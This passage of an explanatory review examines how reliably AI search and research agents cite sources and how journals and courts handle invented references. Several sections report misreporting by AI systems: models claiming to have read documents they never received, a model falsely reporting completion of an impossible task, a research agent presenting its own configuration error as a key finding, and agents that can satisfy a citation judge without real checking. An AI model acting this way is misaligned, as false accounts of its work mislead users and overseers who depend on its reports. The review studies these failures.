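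An agent can also earn this reward without good scholarship. The judge accepts search snippets as evidence, so the agent need not open the page. The judge also reads the text from all the cited pages together, so a citation attached to the wrong sentence can still count. The reward is the same whether the agent cites a careful study or a careless web page that states the same fact, and the agent need not look for evidence against its answer. These weaknesses matter more for a report on whether a medicine works than for a puzzle with one right answer.

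The judge seems fairly reliable on such puzzles. Zhang and colleagues manually checked 164 of its decisions about support and agreed with 95.1 per cent of them. But the decisions came from only ten of the agent's attempts, and all concerned short factual statements.

### Real pages that don't support the claim

Search helps models most with citing sources that exist. An address returned by a search engine usually leads to a real page, whereas models without search invented between a tenth and nearly all of their biomedical references. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not extract the text of roughly 15 per cent of the pages listed by nine search assistants and research agents. Some of those pages no longer existed, while others existed but were behind a paywall.

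Unsupported statements are a much bigger problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, built SourceCheckup, which splits a model's answer to a medical question into statements and compares each with the cited sources. They tested seven models on 800 questions. Between 50 and 90 per cent of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but the sources did not support about 30 per cent of its statements, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

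These two figures suggest that the unsupported statements were concentrated in certain answers. If each statement had an independent 70 per cent chance of support, only 49 per cent of answers with two statements would be fully supported, and only 17 per cent of those with five. Readers may therefore get many sound answers before a bad one, which could make them less likely to check.

An earlier version of the research, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports that GPT-4's judgements of sources agreed with doctors' 88 per cent of the time. That agreement is high enough to show that many statements lacked support, but too low to rank models whose scores differ by a few points. Published medical articles do better than the models, with errors in about one in six citations, though the comparison is rough because Wu and colleagues counted statements, not citations.

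Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured citation accuracy and the rate of unsupported statements, which are easy to confuse. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the sentence. It ranged from 40 to 80 per cent across systems. The rate of unsupported statements is the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supports. Suppose an answer makes ten relevant statements and attaches one citation to each of five. If four of the citations are accurate and no listed source supports the other six statements, citation accuracy is 80 per cent, but 60 per cent of the statements are unsupported.

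The rate of unsupported statements was 74.6 per cent for You.com's research agent and 97.5 per cent for Perplexity's. The second figure is hard to believe. If at least 40 per cent of Perplexity's citations were accurate, as the range implies, nearly all the accurate ones must have been attached to a handful of statements. The judge, GPT-5, may also have missed some support, since its decisions had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators' decisions on 100 examples. The broad finding that many statements lacked support is more credible than any one system's score.

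Systems also listed sources they never cited in the answer, which made the research look more extensive than it was. On questions about debated subjects, 54.7 per cent of answers from GPT-5's research agent gave arguments for only one side, compared with 94.8 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot. A one-sided answer can misrepresent the debate even if every citation is sound, as in the muscle research that Greenberg traced.

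Even supported claims may depend on unsuitable sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, which discusses health information, also considers whether a source is adequate for the user's purpose, given its age, the type of study and the patients involved. A trial in young men may fully support a sentence about a drug's side effects and still be a poor guide for an elderly woman.

### References that search only partly corrects

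Opening a source doesn't guarantee that a model will describe it correctly. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search. The researchers gave each model the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete references in BibTeX, a format that reference software uses. Because the titles were real, the test measures bibliographic accuracy, not how often models invent works.

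The models got 83.6 per cent of the details right, but only 50.9 per cent of references were right in every detail.

| Papers | Details correct | References fully correct, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 60.3–68.2% |
| Little cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 42.7–49.6% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23.0–39.3% |

Most mistakes were omissions. The models left out 10.1 per cent of the details and invented 1.8 per cent. The test required only the first author's surname. When the researchers required every surname, accuracy for authors fell from 90.7 to 79.6 per cent.

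The researchers take the drop for recent papers as a sign that models still rely on memory even when they can search. This is probably part of the explanation, but search engines also take time to index new papers. GPT-5's accuracy on papers about artificial intelligence fell from 59.7 per cent for those published in 2025 to 34.6 per cent for those published in 2026. Memory cannot explain that difference, because the model's training data ended before either group appeared.

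The researchers had each model write a reference, then revise it using the matching record from a bibliographic database. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9 to 78.3 per cent, and only 0.8 per cent of details that had been right became wrong. When the model searched and consulted the database in a single step, that error rate was 4.8 per cent. The researchers had used the same retrieval tool to help compile the correct answers, so the test probably favours it. Even so, copying page numbers from a catalogue is an obvious improvement on writing them from memory.

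### Detecting a citation added afterwards

A citation can pass all these tests and still be unfaithful, because the model might have written the same sentence without the source. Khan and Bhuyan's planted-word experiments are one way to detect this. Another is to remove the source and measure how far the sentence's probability falls. Suppose a model gives a sentence about burglary a probability of 90 per cent with Dunmore and Wray's article (the figures here are invented). If the probability falls to 20 per cent without the article, the article mattered, but if it falls only to 88 per cent, the model could have produced the sentence anyway.

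This test can mislead when two articles report the same result, because removing either one changes little even if the model relied on both. In *ContextCite* (2024), Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead remove many random combinations of passages, then fit a formula that estimates how much each contributed to the probability of the model's sentence. Some combinations leave out both articles, which shows whether the model needed at least one of them.

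A third method is to edit the article so that it reports a fall of a third instead of a fifth. If the model still writes "a fifth" and cites the edited article, it got the figure from somewhere else. All three methods require control over what the model reads, which users of a commercial product seldom have.

A source found after a claim was formed can still be worth citing if a failed search would have led the writer to change the claim. When Zhang and colleagues trained agents with the support reward, the agents gradually used their search tools more, while agents rewarded only for right answers used them less. The researchers interpret the increase as agents gathering evidence to verify their answers. But an agent that abandoned an answer for lack of evidence, and found no better one, would have received no reward.

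### When a model says it has read something

Most users can't run these tests, so they may rely on the model's own account of its work. A sentence such as "I checked the figure against the report" is another trust signal, but a model can generate it without opening the report.

Sometimes a document never reaches the model, or only part of it does. An upload may fail, a scanned document may contain no readable text, or the software may cut a long file short, often without an error message. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay credited to Anthropic's Claude, argues that models fill in the missing content with what such documents usually contain.

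OpenAI reported a similar test in August 2025 in the system card for GPT-5, the document that describes the model's safety tests. It asked models questions about charts from scientific papers after removing the charts. Its older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. When OpenAI disabled the models' web browsing tools or made them return errors, GPT-5 was again much less likely than o3 to invent what the tools should have found.

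Models improved, but not steadily. In the system card for GPT-5.2, published in December 2025, OpenAI reported that the model was at first more willing than its predecessor to answer questions about missing images. OpenAI attributed this partly to prompts with strict requirements, such as an instruction to give only a whole number, which left no room to say that the image was missing. With looser prompts, GPT-5.2 did better than its predecessor. Many companies give models equally strict instructions when they build them into other software, so the stricter test reflects some real uses.

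Hetzscholdt also mentions an outside test of the later GPT-5.5, in which the model's output falsely reported completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of attempts. The tasks differ, so this figure can't be compared with the 9 per cent for missing charts. But the result suggests that training a model to report missing images does not stop it from making false statements about its other work.

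Recent research agents have made subtler mistakes. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. GPT-6 Astra set their answer length limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The runs and the figure were real, so a reader who checked only the numbers would have found nothing wrong.

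A model's claim to have read something is easier to check than a person's in one respect, because the software can log every page the model opened and how much of the text it received. If a report isn't in the log, the model's claim to have read it is false. Companies could show the log to users beside the answer. Users couldn't tell from it whether the model used the text, but they could quickly spot false claims of this kind.

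### Research by an employer's standard

Citation tests break research into small pieces. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, instead gave models whole tasks from its own work and graded their work as it would an employee's. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October 2026 with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The highest-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

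Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

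A model that overrates its own draft is less likely to revise it. This is also a reason not to use a model as the only judge of its own reports.

Despite these scores, the models were useful for some tasks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and Epoch had already dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. When a model scores 82 per cent, a person has to do more than the remaining 18 per cent, because someone must find out which parts are wrong. Epoch is also only one organisation applying its own standard, and other employers might accept work that it would send back.

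Another test points to a similar weakness. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but overlooked details that could be found only by combining several sources. The best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3 per cent of the tasks.

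### Which checks the models now make

Search agents now do some real checking. They find sources that exist, open many of them, and often cite pages that support what they write. They can also get most references right when they have a catalogue record to copy from. These systems have therefore learned more than the appearance of citation. Most of the detailed measurements are of models released in 2025 or early 2026, and newer models may well do better.

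But models do this checking unevenly, and mostly where developers have built it in or rewarded it. Zhang and colleagues' agents gathered less evidence when only the right answer counted, so premise 3 still holds as a claim about what training does by itself. Rewarding models for supported statements helps, but it tests only whether some retrieved text agrees with a statement. A good referee also asks whether the source is reliable, whether other studies disagree, and whether the author would have noticed if the evidence had pointed the other way. Automatic rewards for these checks are much harder to write, and the one-sided answers and misread experiments suggest that models still often fail them.

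## Invented references in journals and courts

Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who detects fabricated papers, that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference. Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, report that its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but that it named the wrong journal and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dental paper said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, and that the team had checked the references it found this way but this one had slipped in during drafting. In March the journal corrected the paper to cite the real preprint. The correction doesn't show whether anyone had read the preprint before writing the sentence that cites it.

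Journal articles and court filings have named authors, whom editors, referees and judges can penalise. If accountability works as premise 1 supposes, journals and courts should catch invented references or deter people from submitting them.

### Two ways of counting

Two teams published large-scale counts of invented references in May 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao and colleagues, covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from a 10 per cent sample of recent biomedical journal articles in PubMed Central.

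A program extracted each reference's title and looked for a similar one in two large databases. When it found none, a language model removed entries that did not look like academic works, and the program tidied the remaining titles and searched again. Titles that still had no match were searched for in Google Scholar. Some references that fail all these searches are real works that the databases lack or that the program misread, so the researchers did not call any particular reference invented. They measured how often searches had failed before language models were widely used, and counted only the excess over that rate. For example, if 10 references in 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 had none in 2025, the estimate of invented references for 2025 would be 4 in 1,000.

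By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to the end of the year, Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four collections in 2025. They regard this as a lower bound because their matching is lenient. For instance, they accept a title that Google Scholar lists as cited by several papers, so the article that Elsevier made up as a formatting example would probably have passed as real.

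Maxim Topaz and colleagues, who also tested the 26 models on biomedical references, published the other count as a letter in *The Lancet*. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their method. They checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central that carried a DOI or a PubMed number. A program retrieved the record behind each identifier and compared it with the reference. If the two disagreed, it searched four databases for the title. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of the databases, and as an error if the title was real but the identifier was wrong.

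Researchers using a computer program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The proportion of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers put the program's precision at 91 per cent, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged may be real. According to Practical Neurology, they did not estimate how many fabrications the program missed.

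### From one reference in 370 to one in 24,000

Both teams examined PubMed Central, but Zhao and colleagues' rate is about 65 times higher. They found 0.27 per cent, or one reference in 370, compared with the other team's 4,046 in 97.1 million, which is 0.0042 per cent, or one in 24,000.

Timing explains part of the gap, since the *Lancet* figure averages over three years and invented references were rare in 2023. For papers from the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Their whole audit covered 2.47 million papers, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, so they checked about 39 references per paper. If that average also held for late 2025, the rate per reference was 51.3 ÷ (10,000 × 39), or about 0.013 per cent.

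| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical references | 19.2 million | 97.1 million, all with an identifier |
| What counts as invented | Unmatched titles above the earlier rate | Identifier does not match and no database has the title |
| January 2023 to February 2026 | Not estimated | 0.0042%, or one in 24,000 |
| Late 2025 | 0.27%, or one in 370 (August) | About 0.013%, or one in 7,700 (October to December) |

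That still leaves a roughly 20-fold difference. The most likely reason is that Topaz and colleagues left out more than a fifth of the references in the papers they studied because those references had no identifier. Publishers often add identifiers by matching references to a catalogue, and an invented work usually has no match.

If both estimates are right, about 77,000 of every 100,000 references would carry an identifier, and 10 of these would be invented. The higher rate implies 270 invented references in total, so the other 260 would be among the 23,000 without an identifier. That is about 1.1 per cent of them, which is high but believable.

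The higher estimate may also be too high. Some authors ask a model to format their reference list and don't notice that it has reworded the title of a real paper, so the title has no match. If authors have also begun to cite more material that databases don't cover, the excess would include some of those citations.

Naddaf and Quill's own analysis for *Nature* gives a figure in between. With the company Grounded AI, they ran a checking tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, then examined the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65, at least one reference seemed to lead to no real work. In 22 the references were genuine, and the other 13 were unclear. The 65 amount to about one in 62 of the publications scanned, compared with one in 458 in the *Lancet* audit. The true rate in the sample is probably higher, because nobody checked several hundred other publications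 that the tool had rated as less risky. If one in 62 held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

The true rate in biomedicine is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The steep rise is much better established, because both large audits found it with different methods.

### Who cites invented works, and who lets them through

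In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two invented references. Other cases were much worse. In a 2025 article on urinary surgery, 60 per cent of the 30 references checked were made up. Each made-up reference was on the article's narrow subject and credited to real urologists.

Zhao and colleagues compared papers that contained unmatched references with others from the same field and period. By 2022, the last authors on papers with invented references had published 62 per cent less than their counterparts on arXiv and 27 per cent less in PubMed Central. By 2025 they had largely caught up. This fits the idea that models help inexperienced researchers write many more papers, though newcomers are also less likely to notice that a cited work doesn't exist. Papers by larger teams had lower rates of invented references.

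An estimated 78.8 per cent of the invented references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in the manuscripts that moderators rejected as in those they accepted. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

Journals appear to catch few of the invented references in the preprints they go on to publish. In 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and later appeared in journals, 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published version. This group excludes preprints that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem references in submissions as in published articles, which suggests that publishers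 stop a large share of them. However, his company sells the tool, and the submissions came from pilot programmes that may not be typical.

Journals sometimes publish fake references that anyone could have caught. Retraction Watch's *librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes an article in a Springer Nature journal in which 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author said the list was a mistake and supplied a replacement, which contained more non-existent works, and then a third list of real ones. The author replaced the whole list twice without changing the text, and so probably did not write the text from those sources.

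### How far language models are to blame

Neither team watched anyone use a model, so their evidence is circumstantial. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of machine-written prose had more invented references. The correlation was 0.44, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. Individual papers showed the same pattern. But a careless author may let a model write the abstract and also neglect references that the model did not supply.

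Invented references increased most sharply from mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that language models played a part, but the delay needs explaining. Topaz and colleagues attribute it to the time that articles take to reach publication. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay in preprints, which appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors began to rely on models for references after companies added search and research assistants. This is possible, but models with search invent far fewer references, so the increase would require many more authors to have started using them this way.

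Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct, changes in which journals PubMed Central covers, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent articles. They found that two people were the core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, and that these papers contained 15 fabricated references on subjects from gene editing to gut bacteria. Paper mills can use language models too, so these explanations overlap.

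Denny and colleagues provide some support from a smaller field, computing education, where the only invented references they could confirm were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At SIGCSE, the largest conference in their study, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Language models are probably the main cause of the increase, since so many fields changed at about the same time, but the audits can't show where any particular reference came from.

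### Sanctions in court

Lawyers ought to be more careful than scholars, because their opponents are paid to find their mistakes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first well-known case, a passenger's lawyers cited court decisions that the airline's lawyers could not find. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and ChatGPT had answered that it was. On 22 June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Charlotin's public database of rulings like this one, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists ten fabricated cases in their filings.

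Willison (2025), who writes about language models, hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. By May 2025, Charlotin's database had 116 cases from 12 countries. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives the total on 4 June 2026 as 1,545, and Vaquill gives 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. The total grew by five cases a day over those four months. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder, or from Charlotin adding older decisions.

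Penalties have also become heavier. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Ending a case this way may also hurt a client who had no part in the mistake. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, and Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that it referred him to the state bar, which can discipline lawyers. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose appeal against a murder conviction included police testimony invented by ChatGPT, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

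Florida's court rules now also require filings to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions this rule, along with a 2025 study in which specialised legal research tools, which retrieve real documents, still hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Lawyers who use these tools therefore still need to look up the cases.

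The threat of losing a law licence can only deter lawyers, and not everyone who files court documents is one. A study summarised in thenote.app's *AI Hallucinations Are Exploding In U.S. Courts, New Study Finds* found that people representing themselves were responsible for over 60 per cent of the recorded incidents in the US.

### Bans and late rejections

Machine-learning conferences have also accepted papers with invented references. GPTZero, an AI-detection company, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that the company confirmed at least 100 invented references in 51 papers, each of which at least three reviewers had assessed. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined 100 of these references and counted 53 papers containing them. Both counts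 are about 1 per cent of the papers.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are probably hallucinated. Its definition includes references with substantially wrong author lists, even if the title is real. Models make this mistake very often, but it is usually a bibliographic error rather than a fabrication.

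ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, treats hallucinated references as a violation of its code of ethics and rejects papers that contain them without further review. For its 2026 meeting, GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000, in around 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. The organisers rejected every paper in which they confirmed that a reference was invented, but would not tell Naddaf and Quill how many there were.

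The organisers of ACL 2026, a conference on language technology, acted later and more harshly. They rejected over 100 papers they had already accepted, after a final check found references to non-existent works and human experts reviewed everything the software flagged. Some authors might already have booked their travel. The authors can resubmit only through the normal process.

NeurIPS also rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, 18.4 per cent of the total, for substantial use of AI, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026). The organisers relied mainly on a detector that estimates how much of the text a model wrote. The detector tests the style of the writing and can't show whether an author checked the references.

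In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, such as hallucinated references or a leftover comment from the model offering to make changes. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that with such evidence "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in 404 Media). He said that after the ban, arXiv would accept an author's work only once a peer-reviewed journal or conference had accepted it. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, later described a milder rule to CERN Courier (2026), under which authors can ask for reinstatement and only some must show peer-reviewed work, usually for three submissions.

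Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would not suspend everyone but would leave the group to identify and discipline the person responsible.

Journals are less consistent. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors do not affect the conclusions. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She does not let those authors resubmit.

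### False alarms

A ban is fair only if the reference doesn't exist, and software is often wrong about this. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked the references by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had serious problems, from wrong identifiers to works that nobody could find.

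| Checker | Problem references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 of 33 (97%) | 36 of 71 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 of 33 (94%) | 34 of 71 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 of 33 (88%) | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 of 33 (73%) | 53 of 71 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 of 33 (55%) | 20 of 71 (28%) |

Three documents are too few for precise rates, and HalRef's design suits papers in one conference's format. Results also depend heavily on settings. Russinovich and colleagues, who built RefChecker, usually found that fewer than 1 per cent of references were hallucinated, which would have been impossible if the program had wrongly flagged half of the sound ones. They ignored minor discrepancies and ran a further web search for doubtful cases, at about four cents per paper in one large scan.

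General-purpose models can be just as unreliable when checking references. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPT-5.2 flagged nearly half of all genuine references as fake, whereas the specialised tool CiteAudit was right 97.2 per cent of the time.

Even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble when invented references are rare. Suppose a journal checks 10,000 references, of which 27 are invented, with a tool that catches 26 of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 226 references, of which about 200 would be genuine. Similarly, only 30 of the 464 candidates that Denny and colleagues examined turned out to be invented.

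In January 2026 H. Kemal İlter reported that 17 per cent of the citations in 50 surveys of language models were "phantoms". After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter checked the survey authors' source files and withdrew this headline result in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026). None of the 939 phantoms was a fabrication. Of these, 652 were real works and 208 matched no reference, probably because they were scraps of tables or captions. His first program had also failed to read any citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications he eventually found.

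The corrected rate is 0.14 per cent of references, lower than Zhao and colleagues' 0.39 per cent for arXiv. But 11 of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so another 50 surveys could give quite a different result. Two of the fabrications combined a real paper's arXiv number with invented authors and an altered title. A program that checked only whether the number existed would have missed them.

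### Whether authors have become more careful

There is little evidence yet that sanctions have made authors more careful. The large audits can't show whether they have, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the *Lancet* data in February 2026, before arXiv announced its ban. Someone would have to repeat the audits with later papers to find out.

The courts have been imposing penalties for longer, but recorded errors in US filings show no sign of falling. They rose from 25 in early 2025 to 249 in the last quarter of that year, and stayed near that level in the first quarter of 2026. If the US share of Charlotin's cases stayed the same, his later totals imply about 300 new US cases a quarter, so the count may not have leveled off. Nobody knows how many filings are written with a model's help. If that number is growing quickly, the total could rise even while lawyers check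 more often than before.

*GhostCite* (2026) surveyed researchers, and 41.5 per cent said they copied references in BibTeX format without checking them. When they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4 per cent said they did nothing. The survey had only 94 usable responses and came before the toughest sanctions.

The risk of exposure after publication also remains low. Particle.news reports that publishers had not retracted about 98.4 per cent of the 2,810 papers flagged in the *Lancet* audit, which leaves around 45 retractions. A one-year ban is a severe penalty, but an author who expects nobody to check has little reason to fear it.

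Editors have changed their habits more clearly than authors have. Johnston says she now makes checks she did not make before 2025, and several publishers screen references when a paper arrives. Moderators at arXiv would struggle to do this by hand. The site's nearly 300 volunteers handle about 1,000 papers a day, according to 澎湃新闻 (2026). At 30 references a paper, the average for the arXiv papers in Zhao and colleagues' data, each volunteer would need to check about 100 references a day. Dietterich says that screening with language models is still far from ready. In October arXiv began limiting each author to two papers a month. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), it still received 42,000 papers that month. It had received about 30,000 a month in the spring.

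Most of these rules and tools target nonexistent works, so they do little about quotation errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI and filed a brief with made-up quotations attributed to real cases. The firm had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that the quotations did not exist, he filed a new version without the quotation marks, but it still misdescribed the cases. The court fined him $2,500.

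## Who answers for a model's citation

A court could fine the lawyer who misdescribed real cases because he signed the brief. If a chatbot misdescribes the same cases to someone at home, nobody has signed the answer. How much this matters depends on what accountability adds to verification. Two thought experiments help separate accountability from verification.

### The machine and the scholar

In a hypothetical case, a machine and a scholar each write a footnote to a sentence about the safe dose of a drug. The machine opens every source before citing it, reads the whole text and drops any claim the source does not support. It has no money, it does not care about its reputation, and nobody can trace its owner. The scholar signs everything he publishes and checks none of it. He has a salary and a house, so readers he misleads can sue him.

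A reader who only wants to know whether the footnote is right should trust the machine's over the scholar's. Penalties make citations more reliable by giving authors a reason to check, and this scholar did not check. Holding him liable can help the reader only after something has gone wrong.

That help would have to be substantial to make up for the scholar's mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gets one footnote in 50 wrong and the scholar one in five, and that relying on a wrong one costs the reader £1,000. Her expected loss per footnote is £20 with the model and £200 with the scholar. To do as well with the scholar, she would have to recover 90 per cent of her losses from him, which is unlikely because people rarely sue over a footnote.

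But the example assumes that the machine checks. A real reader would have to find out whether it does, and she could not rely on the machine's own statement, because a model's output sometimes includes false claims to have read a source. She could look up a sample of its footnotes or rely on someone who had tested it, preferably someone with something to lose by being wrong. The test would cover only the machine as it was that day, and an untraceable owner could replace it with a cheaper one overnight. So she still needs accountability from the people who vouch for the machine.

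The calculation also leaves out one of the scholar's advantages. If someone exposes his mistake, a journal can print a correction for later readers. Nobody can make the machine's owner issue a correction, so the machine may go on giving the wrong dose.

### Trust in a person's character

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that much of what experts know depends on trusting other people. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, discussed a physics experiment whose report had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. The argument, which he developed further in 1991, goes roughly like this:

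1. A researcher often cannot obtain or assess a colleague's evidence.
2. She can still have good reason to believe his result, if she has good reason to think that he has the evidence.
3. Whether he has it depends on his honesty, his competence, his care and his sense of what he does not know.
4. What she knows therefore depends partly on his character.

A footnote shows where the evidence is, but it doesn't solve the problem in step 1 for most readers, because they still have to trust the source it cites. For example, a doctor who follows a note to a clinical trial cannot see the patients' records.

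Susann Wagenknecht, who studied two research groups, argued that scientists do not trust one another blindly but question colleagues, watch them work and compare what they say with other evidence. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, accepts that this is true of competence but thinks colleagues assume honesty by default, partly because it is wrong to doubt a member of one's group without a reason. This moral reason does not seem to apply to chatbots. Doubting a chatbot's footnote wrongs nobody, so a reader can be as suspicious as its error rate warrants.

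In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) rejects Hardwig's conclusion and argues that scientists can rely on colleagues without trusting them. On this account, trusting someone means assuming that they will succeed, while relying on them means assuming only that they can succeed and are trying to. The best baseball hitters miss more often than they hit, so a manager relies on them without trusting them to hit the ball. Similarly, a lost hiker may rely on a stranger's uncertain directions and ask again at the next opportunity.

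Machery also describes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after his first exciting results, and later discovered that he had made up data. Machery advises her to rely on colleagues when she has real evidence of their competence and intentions.

Readers can apply half of this advice to a model fairly easily, because researchers can measure how often its citations are right. The other half is harder to apply, since a model may not have intentions. The nearest substitutes are evidence about what its developers rewarded and a log of the pages it opened. With a good log, a reader might know more about how a model worked than she does about how most authors work. Hardwig's argument therefore explains why a reader needs something in place of character, but it doesn't rule out relying on a model.

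### A duty to give reasons

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), treats assertion as taking on a commitment. Someone who asserts that a port will reopen by June allows listeners to plan on it, and owes them reasons if they ask. Listeners keep track of each speaker's commitments and whether the speaker was entitled to make them. Brandom calls this scorekeeping.

On Brandom's account, a speaker can also answer a challenge by deferring to the person who made the claim first. A footnote is a written way of doing this. A writer who cites Dunmore and Wray for a fall in burglary refers any challenge to them. If they reported only a fall in the *fear* of burglary, they never made the claim, and the writer has to defend it. If the article does not exist, the writer has no one to defer to.

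Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, point out that advanced chatbots also defend and explain what they have said, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and retract claims that turn out to be unsupported. But a chatbot may retract a claim in one conversation and repeat it to the next user. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes the difference in Brandom's terms, saying that a model's output prompts people to keep score without the model keeping score itself. A model with a lasting record of its claims and corrections would come closer to keeping score, though it still might not face any consequences for failing to defend its claims.

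*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) uses Brandom to explain what is wrong with overclaiming. If a writer says that sleep deprivation "without question" destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned, readers may reason from this as if the evidence were settled. Bakhshi also compares 75 essays by four models with 150 that people wrote before ChatGPT. Phrases that gesture at uncertainty without identifying any evidence were about twice as dense in the models' essays. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, which told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human authors did not have.

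### Whether a model can assert anything

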